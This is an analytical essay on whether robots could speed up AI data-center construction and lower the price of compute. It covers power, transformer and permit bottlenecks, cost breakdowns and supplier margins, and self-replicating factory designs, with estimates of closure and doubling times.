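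Water is a smaller obstacle than electricity in most places, because the owner can choose how much to use. Removing all the heat from a gigawatt of computers by evaporation would take about 36,000 cubic meters of water a day, roughly what 100,000 Americans use at home. A closed system, like the one at OpenAI's Abilene site, circulates the same water through sealed pipes and cools it with fans and chillers. It needs little water after the first filling but uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. An owner who wants evaporative cooling in a dry region may have to negotiate for years over water rights, which robots can't speed up.

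### Which waits robots could shorten

| Requirement | Current wait | Robots could shorten | Robots could help indirectly | Robots could not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 5–15 years for major works | Building lines and substations | Power made on site, which avoids the queue | Grid rules, rights of way, disputes over who pays |
| Gas turbines | 3–5 years | Shortages of factory space and assembly workers | Cheaper foundries for blades and forgings | Testing new suppliers, makers' fear of a glut |
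| Large transformers | 2.5–4 years | Shortages of factories and winders | More steel and copper | Tariffs, custom specifications |
| Land and environmental permits | Often 1–2 years, plus appeals | Almost nothing | Quieter or cleaner designs that draw fewer objections | Legal review, public consent |
| Water | Varies by location | Laying pipes | Closed cooling systems and the power to run them | Water rights |

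These waits happen at the same time, so the longest one determines the opening date. Suppose a building takes two years, its transformers two and a half, and its grid connection five. Robots that put up the building in one year would not make it open any sooner. If the owner could get power on site within two years, the transformers would become the limit, and robots that sped up transformer production could save up to six months. Faster construction would make a difference only after that.

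At the BlackRock summit in early 2026, several months before Collison raised his objection, Altman gave a stronger answer to it. According to Rev, he said that the limit kept moving between turbines, transformers, memory fabs and construction, but that wherever it was, people told him that going faster would take more skilled tradespeople. If he is right, a robot that can do many trades is useful because its owner can move it to wherever the shortage is worst. Altman had a reason to emphasize labor, since he was announcing a training partnership with the building trades unions that day, but transformer and turbine makers do report labor shortages.

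### Turbines or solar panels

Altman named turbines and solar panels as power equipment that robots might build. He presumably meant gas turbines. In October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he had picked natural gas as the most likely short-term source of more power, and fusion and solar as the long-term winners.

A one-gigawatt gas plant needs little land, perhaps 50 acres, and runs day and night. An efficient one burns about 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, so it needs a large pipeline. Pipelines and compressor stations can take longer to develop than the power plant, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2025). Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* noted that the turbine requires nickel alloys and cobalt, which other industries also want.

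Solar panels require far more land but much simpler factories. Manufacturers can already make more than 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, well above what the world installs. Most of the factories are in China, though, and tariffs make Chinese panels expensive in the United States. The main materials are silicon, glass, aluminum, copper and some silver. Panel factories are highly automated, so robots would help most with installation, where machines already drive piles and place panels.

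Solar suits robots better than turbines do, because building a solar farm means repeating the same few movements millions of times on open ground. A badly mounted panel also costs little to fix, while a flawed turbine blade can wreck the machine. Robots can build the farm one field at a time, and the finished fields can produce power while they build the rest.

Solar can be built quickly without robots, though. According to OpenAI's 2025 paper, China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of total US capacity. Roughly 277 gigawatts of it was solar, and human crews did nearly all the work. China had the factories, the land and government permission, which supports Collison's view of what is missing in America.

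### One gigawatt from the sun

A steady gigawatt means 24 gigawatt-hours a day. Assume a sunny site in West Texas where panels turn to follow the sun and average 25 percent of their rated output over the year. Each gigawatt of panels then produces six gigawatt-hours a day. Assume also that the panels run the data center directly for nine hours and that batteries run it for the other 15, returning 90 percent of the energy put into them. The panel capacity P, in gigawatts, has to satisfy

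6P = 9 + 15/0.9

which gives P ≈ 4.3. The batteries have to deliver 15 gigawatt-hours a night.

If panels produce 220 watts per square meter in full sun, 4.3 gigawatts requires about 19.5 square kilometers of panels. Rows need space between them for access and to avoid shading each other. If the farm takes up four times the panel area, it covers about 78 square kilometers (30 square miles, or 19,000 acres). At 550 watts per panel, it needs 7.8 million panels. Fifty machines, each placing one panel a minute for ten hours a day, would take about 260 days to install them.

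This works for an average day. If the panels produce 30 percent less in December, the owner needs about 6.1 gigawatts of panels on 27,000 acres. Several dark days in a row would still drain the batteries, so the site would need backup generators or customers who could wait for their computing. The engineer Casey Handmer discussed 50,000-acre solar data centers on the Dwarkesh Podcast. By the winter estimate above, a site that size could support about 1.8 gigawatts through an ordinary winter.

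The smaller version would cost around $6.5 billion, about an eighth of the price of the data center, at $1 per watt of panels and $150 per kilowatt-hour of batteries. Repeating this every week would be harder. Fifty-two such farms a year would need about 220 gigawatts of panels, which existing factories could probably supply, and 780 gigawatt-hours of batteries, more than twice what the world installed for grid storage in 2025. They would also cover about 1,560 square miles every year, the size of Rhode Island. Robots could build on that much land, but OpenAI or its partners would first have to persuade people to allow the construction.

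### Local opposition

Seven in ten Americans oppose having a data center built in their area, and 48 percent are strongly opposed, according to a May Gallup poll cited in *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Only 8 percent of the opponents live near one, so promises to reduce noise at particular sites may not change many minds. In a Pew survey, 67 percent of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were mostly bad for household energy costs.

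By May, local opposition had blocked or stalled at least 48 projects representing $156 billion of investment. By July, officials had proposed more than 120 moratoriums in 38 states. Some of these may never become law, but a proposed ban can still make a developer look for another site. In August, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to examine data centers before letting them connect to the grid. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, cited a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50 to 60 percent of data center capacity would come online as planned. Martucci blamed shortages of skilled labor and equipment as well as local opposition.

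The backlash has not stopped OpenAI from adding large sites, including a Georgia project with a contract for 3.2 gigawatts of power. In Europe, grid capacity limits data centers more than public opinion does, according to *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits* (Constantin, 2026).

Altman conceded to TIME in August that "people hate data centers—right now, at least". He said on Cheeky Pint that the AI field had not done a great job of explaining why the technology's possible harms were worth it. A few days later, *OpenAI considers rebranding data centers to 'AI compute campuses'*, in Tom's Hardware, relayed an Axios report that OpenAI was preparing a public relations campaign and might rename its data centers. The company also planned agreements with local communities and commitments on infrastructure. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs,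 expected AI to be a major issue in the 2028 presidential election.

The new name will probably do little on its own, because people's main complaints are about bills, water and noise. The agreements could do more if OpenAI used them to pay for grid upgrades or to guarantee that households would not pay more for electricity. Robots could help by making on-site power cheaper, which would somewhat limit increases in local bills. But they could also increase opposition by threatening construction jobs like those that helped OpenAI win support in Ohio.

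### From electrons to parts and chips

In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman why the industry didn't just make more GPUs. "Because we need to make more electrons," Altman replied, meaning electricity. When Cowen asked which one thing would give him more compute, Altman again said "electrons". On Cheeky Pint a year later, he put more emphasis on parts and memory.

The change partly reflects the jump in memory prices between the two interviews. Altman's views changed less than these quotes suggest. He already wanted more capacity from TSMC in October 2025, and a year later he still wanted robots to build power equipment. Energy remains a constraint, with GE Vernova's reservations now running to 2031.

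If robots are good at solar farms but not at chip fabs, OpenAI could end up in a position like China's, with plenty of power but too few chips.

Better efficiency relieves both shortages. At the BlackRock summit, Altman said he was "hoping for a miracle" in efficiency per watt, to give the industry time to build. He said the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold in roughly 16 months, between OpenAI's first reasoning model and GPT-5.4. Demand grew so fast over the same period that OpenAI was still short of compute.

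## How much robot labor could lower the price of compute

Replacing only the workers on the building site with robots would probably cut the cost of a new data center by less than a tenth, even if the robots' labor were free. Servers account for most of the cost, and much of a server's price is profit for the companies that design and make its chips. Altman's goal of very cheap compute therefore depends more on whether robots can replace labor in the suppliers' factories, and on what the suppliers charge afterward.

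### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimated in May 2026 that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. The estimate assumes that a large American cloud company owns the site, takes all its power from the grid and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 racks.

To add building costs to running costs, Epoch AI converts each purchase into an annual charge. The usual formula is

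A = K · i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

where K is the purchase price, n is the life of the item in years and i is the yearly cost of the money tied up in it. For servers and network equipment, the charge comes to 24 percent of the price each year. For the building, which lasts longer, it is 13 percent. The whole data center then costs $8.5 billion a year, and servers account for 60 percent of that.

These figures imply roughly $21 billion for servers, $3 billion for the network and $14 billion for the building with its power and cooling equipment. Most of that $14 billion also goes to machinery. ConstructConnect, citing the consultancy Turner & Townsend, reports that electrical systems account for 48 to 54 percent of construction costs, mechanical systems such as cooling for 22 to 33 percent, and the structure for only 9 to 14 percent. The walls, floors and roof of a gigawatt site would therefore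 cost less than $2 billion.

Electricity is a small part of the total. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, and 14 percent more electricity for cooling and other overheads. That comes to about $590 million a year, or $3 billion over five years. The investment firm Bernstein estimated $1.3 billion a year, mainly because it assumed a price of 15 cents.

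Bernstein estimates that data centers cost $35 billion per gigawatt to build, while Nvidia has said $50 billion to $60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Some of this gap comes from the choice of chips. Bernstein priced the GB200, and its analyst Stacy Rasgon thought Nvidia was looking ahead to more expensive generations. Foxconn, which assembles the racks, has since estimated that a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips would cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The site's 3,557 racks would cost $9.1 million each, or $32 billion in total.

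Estimates also differ in what they count as a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole site, which includes cooling and other overheads. Counting only server power can therefore make the price per gigawatt almost 50 percent higher for the same data center.

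### Replacing the people on the site

The published estimates don't list the cost of on-site labor separately. Epoch AI's Hub includes it in a figure of $14 billion per gigawatt that also covers land, the structure, and all the power and cooling equipment, so labor must cost much less than that.

The number of workers provides a rough check on labor costs. Abilene's workforce suggested about 8,000 worker-years per gigawatt. At an assumed $150,000 per worker-year, including benefits and overheads, on-site labor would cost $1.2 billion per gigawatt. With the highest reading of the job figures for PORTS-Pike, 26,000 worker-years per gigawatt, it would cost $3.9 billion. The calculations below assume $3.5 billion, a quarter of the $14 billion, which is a high estimate that favors the case for robots.

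If robots did all this work for free, the cost would fall from $38 billion to $34.5 billion, or by 9 percent. If labor is estimated from Abilene's workforce, the cost would fall by only 3 percent. Even under the more generous 9 percent estimate, the annual cost would fall by only about 5 percent, because the labor goes into a building that outlasts several generations of servers.

Countries with cheaper construction offer a real-world comparison. Excluding the computers, a 400-megawatt data center costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. The difference is $4 billion per gigawatt, and lower wages probably explain only part of it, since equipment and materials are often cheaper in China too. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a report from the Centre for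 the Governance of AI, finds that construction costs more in the United States than in the United Arab Emirates, but total costs are similar, partly because American energy is cheaper.

Higher prices for materials and equipment could cancel much of the saving. Data center construction costs have risen 21 percent since 2024, with copper up 46 percent and transformers up 29 percent, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. That rise accounts for about $2.4 billion of a $14 billion budget. Oxford Economics expects shortages of construction workers to last through the decade, so labor will probably get more expensive too.

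Replacing Abilene's permanent staff of about 300 would save even less. At the same assumed $150,000 each, those workers would cost $45 million a year, less than half a percent of the annual cost of a 1.5-gigawatt site.

Robots might save more by building faster. The low end of Dylan Patel's range for the cost of compute is $10 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, a landlord would collect about $830 million a month from a gigawatt site, and opening four months early would bring forward $3.3 billion of rent, nearly as much as the entire assumed bill for on-site labor. But the site could only open early if the chips, transformers and power connection were ready too.

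### Replacing the people in the suppliers' factories

The price of an electrical transformer includes the wages of the people who wound its coils and made its steel and copper. Altman wants robots to do much of this work too, so an estimate of how much they could lower the price of compute has to include labor in the supply chain.

If labor is a share s of the total cost, and robots do it at a fraction r of the old price, the total falls by

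s(1 − r)

For on-site labor, s is about 0.09. Robots that cost a quarter as much as people would therefore save 7 percent, and free robots would save 9 percent. Savings cannot exceed s however cheap the robots are, so saving more would require robots to do more kinds of work.

The calculation can be extended by first subtracting on-site labor and Nvidia's gross profit, which is what Nvidia keeps after paying to have its chips made, from the $38 billion. Bernstein estimates the gross profit at 29 percent of the total, or about $11 billion here. That leaves $23.5 billion. The assumed split of this remainder is 30 percent labor in suppliers' factories, 25 percent other suppliers' profit, and 45 percent materials, energy and factory equipment. The true split varies between suppliers.

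| Part of the cost, in $ billions | Basis | With today's labor | Free robots on site | Free robots in factories too | Lower chip margins as well |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| On-site labor | Assumed | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labor in suppliers' factories | Assumed | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Materials, energy, factory equipment | Assumed | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Nvidia's gross profit | Bernstein's share | 11 | 11 | 11 | 3.8 |
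| Other suppliers' profits | Assumed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | Epoch AI's total | **38** | **34.5** | **27.5** | **20.3** |

If robots did the work on site and in the factories for free, the cost would fall by 28 percent. If they cost a quarter as much as people, it would fall by 21 percent, to about $30 billion. Costs the robots don't affect would make up 91 percent of that remainder, so even much better robots would hardly lower the price further.

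Replacing workers in chip factories would add very little to the saving. Bernstein estimates that the companies that manufacture the processors receive about $1.1 billion per gigawatt for GB200 chips. If payroll is about an eighth of that, as at Musk's planned factory, replacing all the workers with free robots would save about $140 million per gigawatt, or 0.4 percent of the cost of the data center. The robots would still be worth having if they led to more chips.

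Altman's full loop also includes robots that mine ore, refine metal and build the factory equipment. Some of the $10.5 billion pays for labor at those earlier stages. If half of it does, free robots could save about another $5 billion. This is the best argument that the table understates the possible saving, but achieving that saving would require robots that can do much of the work of heavy industry.

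### What happens to suppliers' profits

Robots don't necessarily eliminate a supplier's profit, and they may increase it. If a transformer maker halves its labor costs while customers are still waiting four years for delivery, it can leave its price unchanged and keep the savings as profit. The shortage of gas turbines has given suppliers similar pricing power. GE Vernova has raised its prices and margins, and it expects profits to grow as it fills orders placed at those higher prices, The Information reported. Buyers might therefore see only some of the savings that robots could make possible in suppliers' factories.

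Nvidia's profit is the largest single cost that could be reduced. Bernstein estimates that GPUs account for 39 percent of the cost of a data center, of which 29 points are Nvidia's gross profit and about 10 are the cost of making the chips. A supplier that accepted a 50 percent gross margin could sell the same chips for about 20 percent of the data center's current cost, a saving of 19 percent. On Epoch AI's total, that would save $7.2 billion, slightly more than the assumed value of all the labor in the suppliers' factories.

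The saving depends on competition rather than robots. Bernstein's 19 percent refers to custom chips like those Broadcom helps its customers design, and OpenAI is trying to capture the saving with its own chip, Jalapeño. Some of the money isn't available to save, because Nvidia's gross profit also pays its engineers, and a company that designs its own chips has to pay engineers too.

Memory makers are harder to avoid, because custom chips need memory too. High-bandwidth memory accounted for 63 percent of AI chip component costs in Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Bernstein's figures predate most of the rise in memory prices, so they probably understate memory makers' current share of a new data center's cost.

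Data center owners also take a profit. Patel quoted $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, which is $1.5 million to $6.5 million more than Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million for an owner. Different assumptions may account for part of the gap, but the owner's profit probably explains much of it. For a company that rents most of its capacity, as OpenAI does, even the low end of the gap is $1.5 billion a year per gigawatt. Free on-site labor would save less than a third of that amount.

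Robots could reduce profits indirectly if they made it easier for new companies to enter these industries. A newcomer that could staff a transformer factory with robots wouldn't need to find experienced winders, and established makers would have to lower their prices or lose orders. This seems plausible for transformers and cooling equipment, but much less so for advanced chips and memory, where newcomers' main obstacles are inexperience and a lack of lithography machines.

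### Altman's $20 billion

Briefly quotes Altman's October 2025 target for a gigawatt of data center capacity as "like $20 billion over that five-year lifecycle of that equipment." He might have meant the price of building the data center, whose equipment lasts five years, or everything the owner spends in those five years, including electricity.

The $20 billion is more likely the price of building it, because the halving of capital costs that Storyboard18 reported would reduce his $47 billion per gigawatt to about $23 billion. The figure almost certainly includes the chips, since the building and its power and cooling equipment already cost only about $14 billion without them. If he also meant to include running costs, those would come to $4.5 billion over five years on Epoch AI's figures, leaving only $15.5 billion for construction and equipment.

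The last column of the table comes to $20.3 billion, so Altman's aim is not absurd. But that total requires free robots on the site and in every supplier's factory, and a large cut in chip margins. With robots that cost a quarter as much as people, the total would be about $23 billion. If factory labor accounts for 15 percent of the $23.5 billion instead of the assumed 30 percent, the total would be about $24 billion even with free robots. If Nvidia kept its margin, the cost could not fall below $27.5 billion unless robots also took over mining, refining and the building of factory equipment.

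In his 2025 essay, Altman described a far larger drop, with the cost of intelligence approaching the cost of electricity. At Epoch AI's prices, five years of electricity costs about $3 billion, a seventh of what the equipment would cost even after Altman's halving. To close that gap, robots would have to do nearly all the work in the supply chain, including mining, and competition would have to remove nearly all the profits.

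Cost per gigawatt is also an awkward target because better chips tend to raise it. Foxconn's figure for Vera Rubin is almost a quarter higher than Epoch AI's for the GB200, but a buyer who got twice as much computing from each watt would still pay less per unit of computing. OpenAI could spend far more than $20 billion per gigawatt and still get much cheaper compute.

The lifespan of the computing equipment affects the annual cost more than on-site labor does. If the equipment lasted seven years, Epoch AI's estimate of that cost would fall 18 percent, from $8.5 billion to $7 billion. If it lasted only three, the estimate would rise to $13 billion. A robot that kept old servers running could therefore be more valuable than one that helped build the site, as long as customers still wanted to use them. But if AI speeds up chip design, owners may want to replace their servers sooner, which would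 raise the annual cost.

### How fast software is lowering the price

Even a 28 percent saving looks small beside the recent fall in the price of AI. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Roodman of Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, the price falls by 28 percent in less than seven weeks. Roodman calculated the cheapest way to reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates.

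In the best-known example of falling prices, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a roughly 725-fold drop, as Tabarrok noted in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026). That works out to about 90-fold a year, which is faster than the average, so it shouldn't be taken as the general trend.

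Some of these gains come from better hardware, but what Roodman and Bye (2026) call the price of thought in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* has fallen six times faster than the price of compute. If the comparison is between continuous rates of decline, compute has become about a third cheaper each year. Free robots throughout the supply chain would lower the price of compute once, by slightly less than it falls in a year at that rate.

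On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent and that of the larger GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 percent. OpenAI also reported that, without changing the GPT-5.6 Sol model itself, it had raised Sol's score on a set of puzzles from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output, by changing how Sol retained its reasoning and managed context. Neither improvement needed a new building, though a price cut can reflect a smaller profit as well as a lower cost.

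Cheaper hardware would still be useful. The 13-fold figure applies to a fixed score, but many customers switch to better models as soon as they appear and give them longer jobs. The research firm Gartner warned that even a 90 percent fall in the cost of running models would not make AI cheaper for businesses (Fortune, 2026). AI agents use far more tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per task, and Gartner doesn't expect AI companies to pass on all their savings. Cheaper hardware would lower the cost of both new and old models. It would also add to any savings from software, and matter more if software progress slowed.

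### Whether the shortage will last

During a shortage, the cost of building compute doesn't determine what customers pay. Anthropic's highest revenue per megawatt, the $50 million that Patel quoted, is almost six times Epoch AI's estimate of what a megawatt costs its owner. With that much demand, the owner or the AI company would probably keep a 9 percent saving on construction. Robots would lower prices mainly by adding capacity, and only if they added it faster than demand grew.

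On the podcast of the venture capital firm a16z on 6 December 2026, Altman said that the compute shortage would ease because "the world has built a lot". Less than six weeks earlier, he had told Collison that demand only goes up. Both remarks can be true if supply grows faster than demand for a while. But ordinary contractors and factories did the building that Altman credited, so if he is right, the shortage will ease before OpenAI's robots can contribute.

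Altman was less hopeful at Stanford in June. He said the shortage would in some sense persist as long as AI kept improving, as 李 reported in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*. He compared AI to energy, which people would use more of if the price fell tenfold. He imagined each person running ten or 100 AI agents at once, and thought demand could keep growing faster than the hardware.

The hardware on order would not support that. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. That is enough for 3 million to 17 million people at ten agents each, while OpenAI's models alone have more than a billion active users. But most of those users won't want ten of the best agents working around the clock, and the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models. How long the shortage lasts depends a good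 deal on how often an efficient model is good enough.

Several analysts expect scarcity to continue. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Dylan Patel said in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026) that investment in computing infrastructure would grow from a little over $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $2 trillion in 2028. He and his interviewer also discussed how compute prices would rise if OpenAI and Anthropic outbid everyone else. Prices could rise this way even while capacity grew quickly, because the two companies earn more from each megawatt than other buyers can.

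Some evidence also supports Altman's more optimistic view. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Newer hardware is better at running agents than its raw computing power suggests. But Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so these two customers could absorb much of the new capacity.

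A glut is also possible. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings to keep building at the same rate. In an August study of Anthropic's finances, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading companies' compute. Lenders could still lose confidence if AI revenue falls short of expectations.

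In a glut, owners would rent out servers for anything above the cost of running them, since they would already have paid for the equipment. By Epoch AI's figures, running costs are about $0.9 million per megawatt a year, roughly a tenth of the full cost. Prices near that level would be lower than robots could achieve by building new data centers, but they would give hardly anyone a reason to build more.

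## How complete the loop must be and how fast it could grow

In Altman's plan, each new data center would add to the capacity for building the next one, so growth would compound. Robots that only put up buildings would lower the price of compute just once. The growth rate would depend on how much of itself the system can make and how long that takes. Several researchers have calculated a doubling time of about a year, but they assume machines that can already do all the work people do.

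### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's lunar factory

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. The machine needs a plan of itself, but the copy needs one too, so the plan would seem to have to contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by having the machine use its instructions in two ways.

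Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a version in which the machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts and follows a tape. It picks up parts, checks each one against the tape, throws back the wrong ones, and joins the right ones together. The finished copy has a blank tape. The parent then copies its own tape onto it, without having to interpret it, and switches the copy on. Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and duplicate when they divide.

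Von Neumann proved that a machine of this sort can copy itself in a more abstract setting, a grid of simple cells that follow fixed rules, so Altman's idea involves no logical contradiction. But a machine in a sea of spare parts only has to assemble them, like a robot that builds servers from delivered components. Altman's loop also has to make the components, which is most of the work.

In the summer of 1980, researchers spent ten weeks on a NASA study of automation in space. One chapter of their report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), proposes a factory on the Moon that would mine its own raw materials and build more factories. A spacecraft would deliver a 100-ton "seed". Robots would level the ground, melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs, and set up a factory 120 meters across under a roof of solar cells. Other robots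 would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around it. One section of the factory would use acid to extract metals and other materials from the soil, another would cast parts and finish them with lasers, and a third would assemble the parts into machines. The seed would need about 1.7 megawatts, roughly 0.2 percent of what a gigawatt data center uses.

The team chose one year as a trial value for the time the seed would take to make its own weight in machinery, then roughly estimated the equipment and power this would require. If each factory builds its own copy, the number doubles every year after the first, which gives 512 factories after ten years. If all the factories work together on one copy at a time, new machines start helping sooner. Freitas and Zachary's formula for that case is

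T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

where T is the time in years and N is the number of factories. The number then doubles roughly every eight months and reaches about 12,000 in ten years, 24 times as many, although each machine works no faster. A data center builder can gain in a similar way by finishing one hall at a time and putting its computers to work while the others are under construction.

The team's hardest problem was closure, the share of its own materials and parts that the factory could make. Earlier studies of space factories had reached 90 to 96 percent, with rockets bringing the rest from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics and ball bearings, which weigh little but are hard to make. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the 1980 team aimed for 100 percent. Its design achieved this on paper by eliminating the need for many rare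 elements and including a seven-ton chip plant that would draw about 20 kilowatts. A plant that small may have been just about plausible for the chips of 1980, but today's AI processors come from fabs that cost around $20 billion.

A self-replicating system needs energy and information as well as parts. NASA's team allowed for people on Earth to supply some of the information by steering the machines remotely, whereas Altman would have AI supply it. Since 1980, AI has made the information much easier to supply, but chips have become far harder to make.

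### What engineers have built since

Nobody has built the lunar factory. *Self-replicating systems* (1980), by von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, outlined a 20-year development and demonstration program for NASA that would have ended around 2000. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) estimated how much equipment and time it would take to start a self-expanding industry on the Moon, and found that most of the technology still to be developed was in robotics and 3D printing.

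Engineers have built machines that copy part of themselves. In 2005 a team at Cornell University demonstrated a small tower of robotic cubes that could stack more cubes into an identical tower within minutes. But people supplied the cubes, each with its motor and electronics already inside. RepRap, a project that began at the University of Bath at about the same time, designed a 3D printer that makes plastic parts for other printers. By 2008 one had printed all the plastic parts for a second machine. These were roughly half of the printer's parts, not counting nuts and bolts, and people still had to buy the motors and circuit boards and assemble everything.

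The Japanese company FANUC went much further toward automating a real factory. In 1980 it announced a plant where robots would make other robots, and expected 100 supervisors to oversee production of about $70 million of equipment in the first year. FANUC still uses robots to make robots. Even so, world production of robot arms, about 570,000 in 2025, takes around eight years to double, as Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* for Epoch AI.

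This slow growth doesn't show that Altman's loop would fail, because FANUC's robots did only a small part of the work needed to make a robot. They could machine and assemble parts, but other companies supplied the metal and the chips. FANUC also had no reason to make more robots than its customers ordered. Altman's robots would have to take over much more of the supply chain, and there would have to be demand for all the compute they produced.

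### Why the last few percent matter

Suppose a share c of the value of each new data center comes from inside the loop, and outside suppliers provide the rest. Each dollar of output then requires 1 − c dollars of imports, meaning goods from outside the loop, wherever they are made. Imports worth M therefore support a total output of

Q = M / (1 − c)

At 90 percent closure, the loop produces ten times the value of its imports, and at 99 percent, a hundred times.

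Applying this to a data center requires a breakdown of its capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), by Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes that semiconductors account for about 49 percent of an AI data center's capital, electrical equipment for 10 percent, construction for 7 percent, machinery for 7 percent, and everything else for the remaining 27 percent. The table uses these shares to show how much a loop could produce as it took over more of the work.

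| What the loop makes | Closure | Output per $1 of imports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buildings and machinery | 14% | $1.16 |
| Electrical equipment too | 24% | $1.32 |
| Everything except semiconductors | 51% | $2.04 |
| Everything except a fifth of the semiconductors | 90% | $10 |
| Everything except a fiftieth of the semiconductors | 99% | $102 |

If robots made everything in a data center except its semiconductors, each dollar of imports would support only twice as much data center capacity. Nearly all the remaining gain would come from making the chips too, which robots will probably learn to do last.

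The most likely imports are AI processors and high-bandwidth memory. A loop that made its own chips would still have to import lithography machines, which aren't used in data centers but are needed in every new advanced chip factory. For at least the first several years, the loop would probably also import turbine blades, magnetic steel for transformers, and magnets and precision gears for the robots' joints.

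Measuring closure by value can be misleading. If chip prices halved, closure in the third row would rise from 51 to 68 percent, even though the loop still made the same parts. The formula also assumes that suppliers will deliver enough of whatever is missing. If the loop makes everything except memory, and memory makers can supply only enough for 20 gigawatts of data centers a year, the loop can complete only 20 gigawatts a year, however little the memory costs. NASA's team therefore asked whether its factory could make every kind of part, enough of each, and all of them fast enough.

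While closure (c) stays below 1, output can grow in the long run only as fast as imports do. Raising closure gives growth a large but temporary boost. With constant imports, going from 51 to 90 percent closure multiplies output by five. If that took five years, output would grow about 38 percent a year and then stop growing. During those years, the growth could easily be mistaken for self-sustaining growth.

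Incomplete closure is less of a problem on Earth than on the Moon, because OpenAI could buy what the loop doesn't make, and its suppliers could expand. Many companies grow quickly while making only a small share of what they use. OpenAI could also copy NASA's approach and design out the parts that are hardest to make. Its data centers could use processors from older kinds of fab that don't need EUV machines, but they would need more chips and more electricity. Huawei has had to make roughly this trade. It would be more attractive to OpenAI if robots made solar power very cheap.

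Human skill is another import. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gives better than even odds that AI will be able to sustain itself without people within ten years, which would amount to full closure. She also suggests milestones that are easier to forecast, such as how many people it takes to keep a given population of AIs running. A measure like that suits Altman's plan better, because OpenAI would benefit greatly from needing a few hundred skilled workers per gigawatt instead of several thousand, even if the loop could never run without them.

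### From output to doubling time

Once closure is complete, the speed of growth depends on how much each machine can produce and how long it lasts. Let a be the new stock that each unit of existing stock produces in a year, and d the share of the stock that wears out. The doubling time is

t = ln 2 / (a − d)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. Suppose that robots, factories and data centers worth $100 billion produce another $50 billion worth in a year, while $20 billion worth wears out. Then a is 0.5, d is 0.2, and the stock doubles in about 2.3 years.

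If output falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the doubling time triples to about seven years, and at 0.2 the stock doesn't grow at all. The doubling time also triples if output stays at 0.5 but the owner uses 40 percent of it for something else. OpenAI would therefore have to choose between using its robots for growth and selling them to households, which Altman also wants to do.

Construction time slows growth further, because a half-built factory produces nothing. If new equipment starts working L years after the loop produces it, the growth rate g has to satisfy

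g = a·e^(−gL) − d

If output and wear stay the same, a one-year delay raises the doubling time from 2.3 to 3.4 years, and a two-year delay raises it to 4.3 years.

Going from one gigawatt a year to Altman's one a week is a 52-fold increase, or about 5.7 doublings. Once the loop works, this would take 2.9 years if output doubled every six months, 5.7 years if it doubled every year, and 11.4 years if it doubled every two years. If a complete loop were producing a gigawatt a year at the start of 2032, the year OpenAI expects PORTS-Pike to be finished, it would reach a gigawatt a week in late 2034, in 2037 or in 2043.

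### Three loops at different speeds

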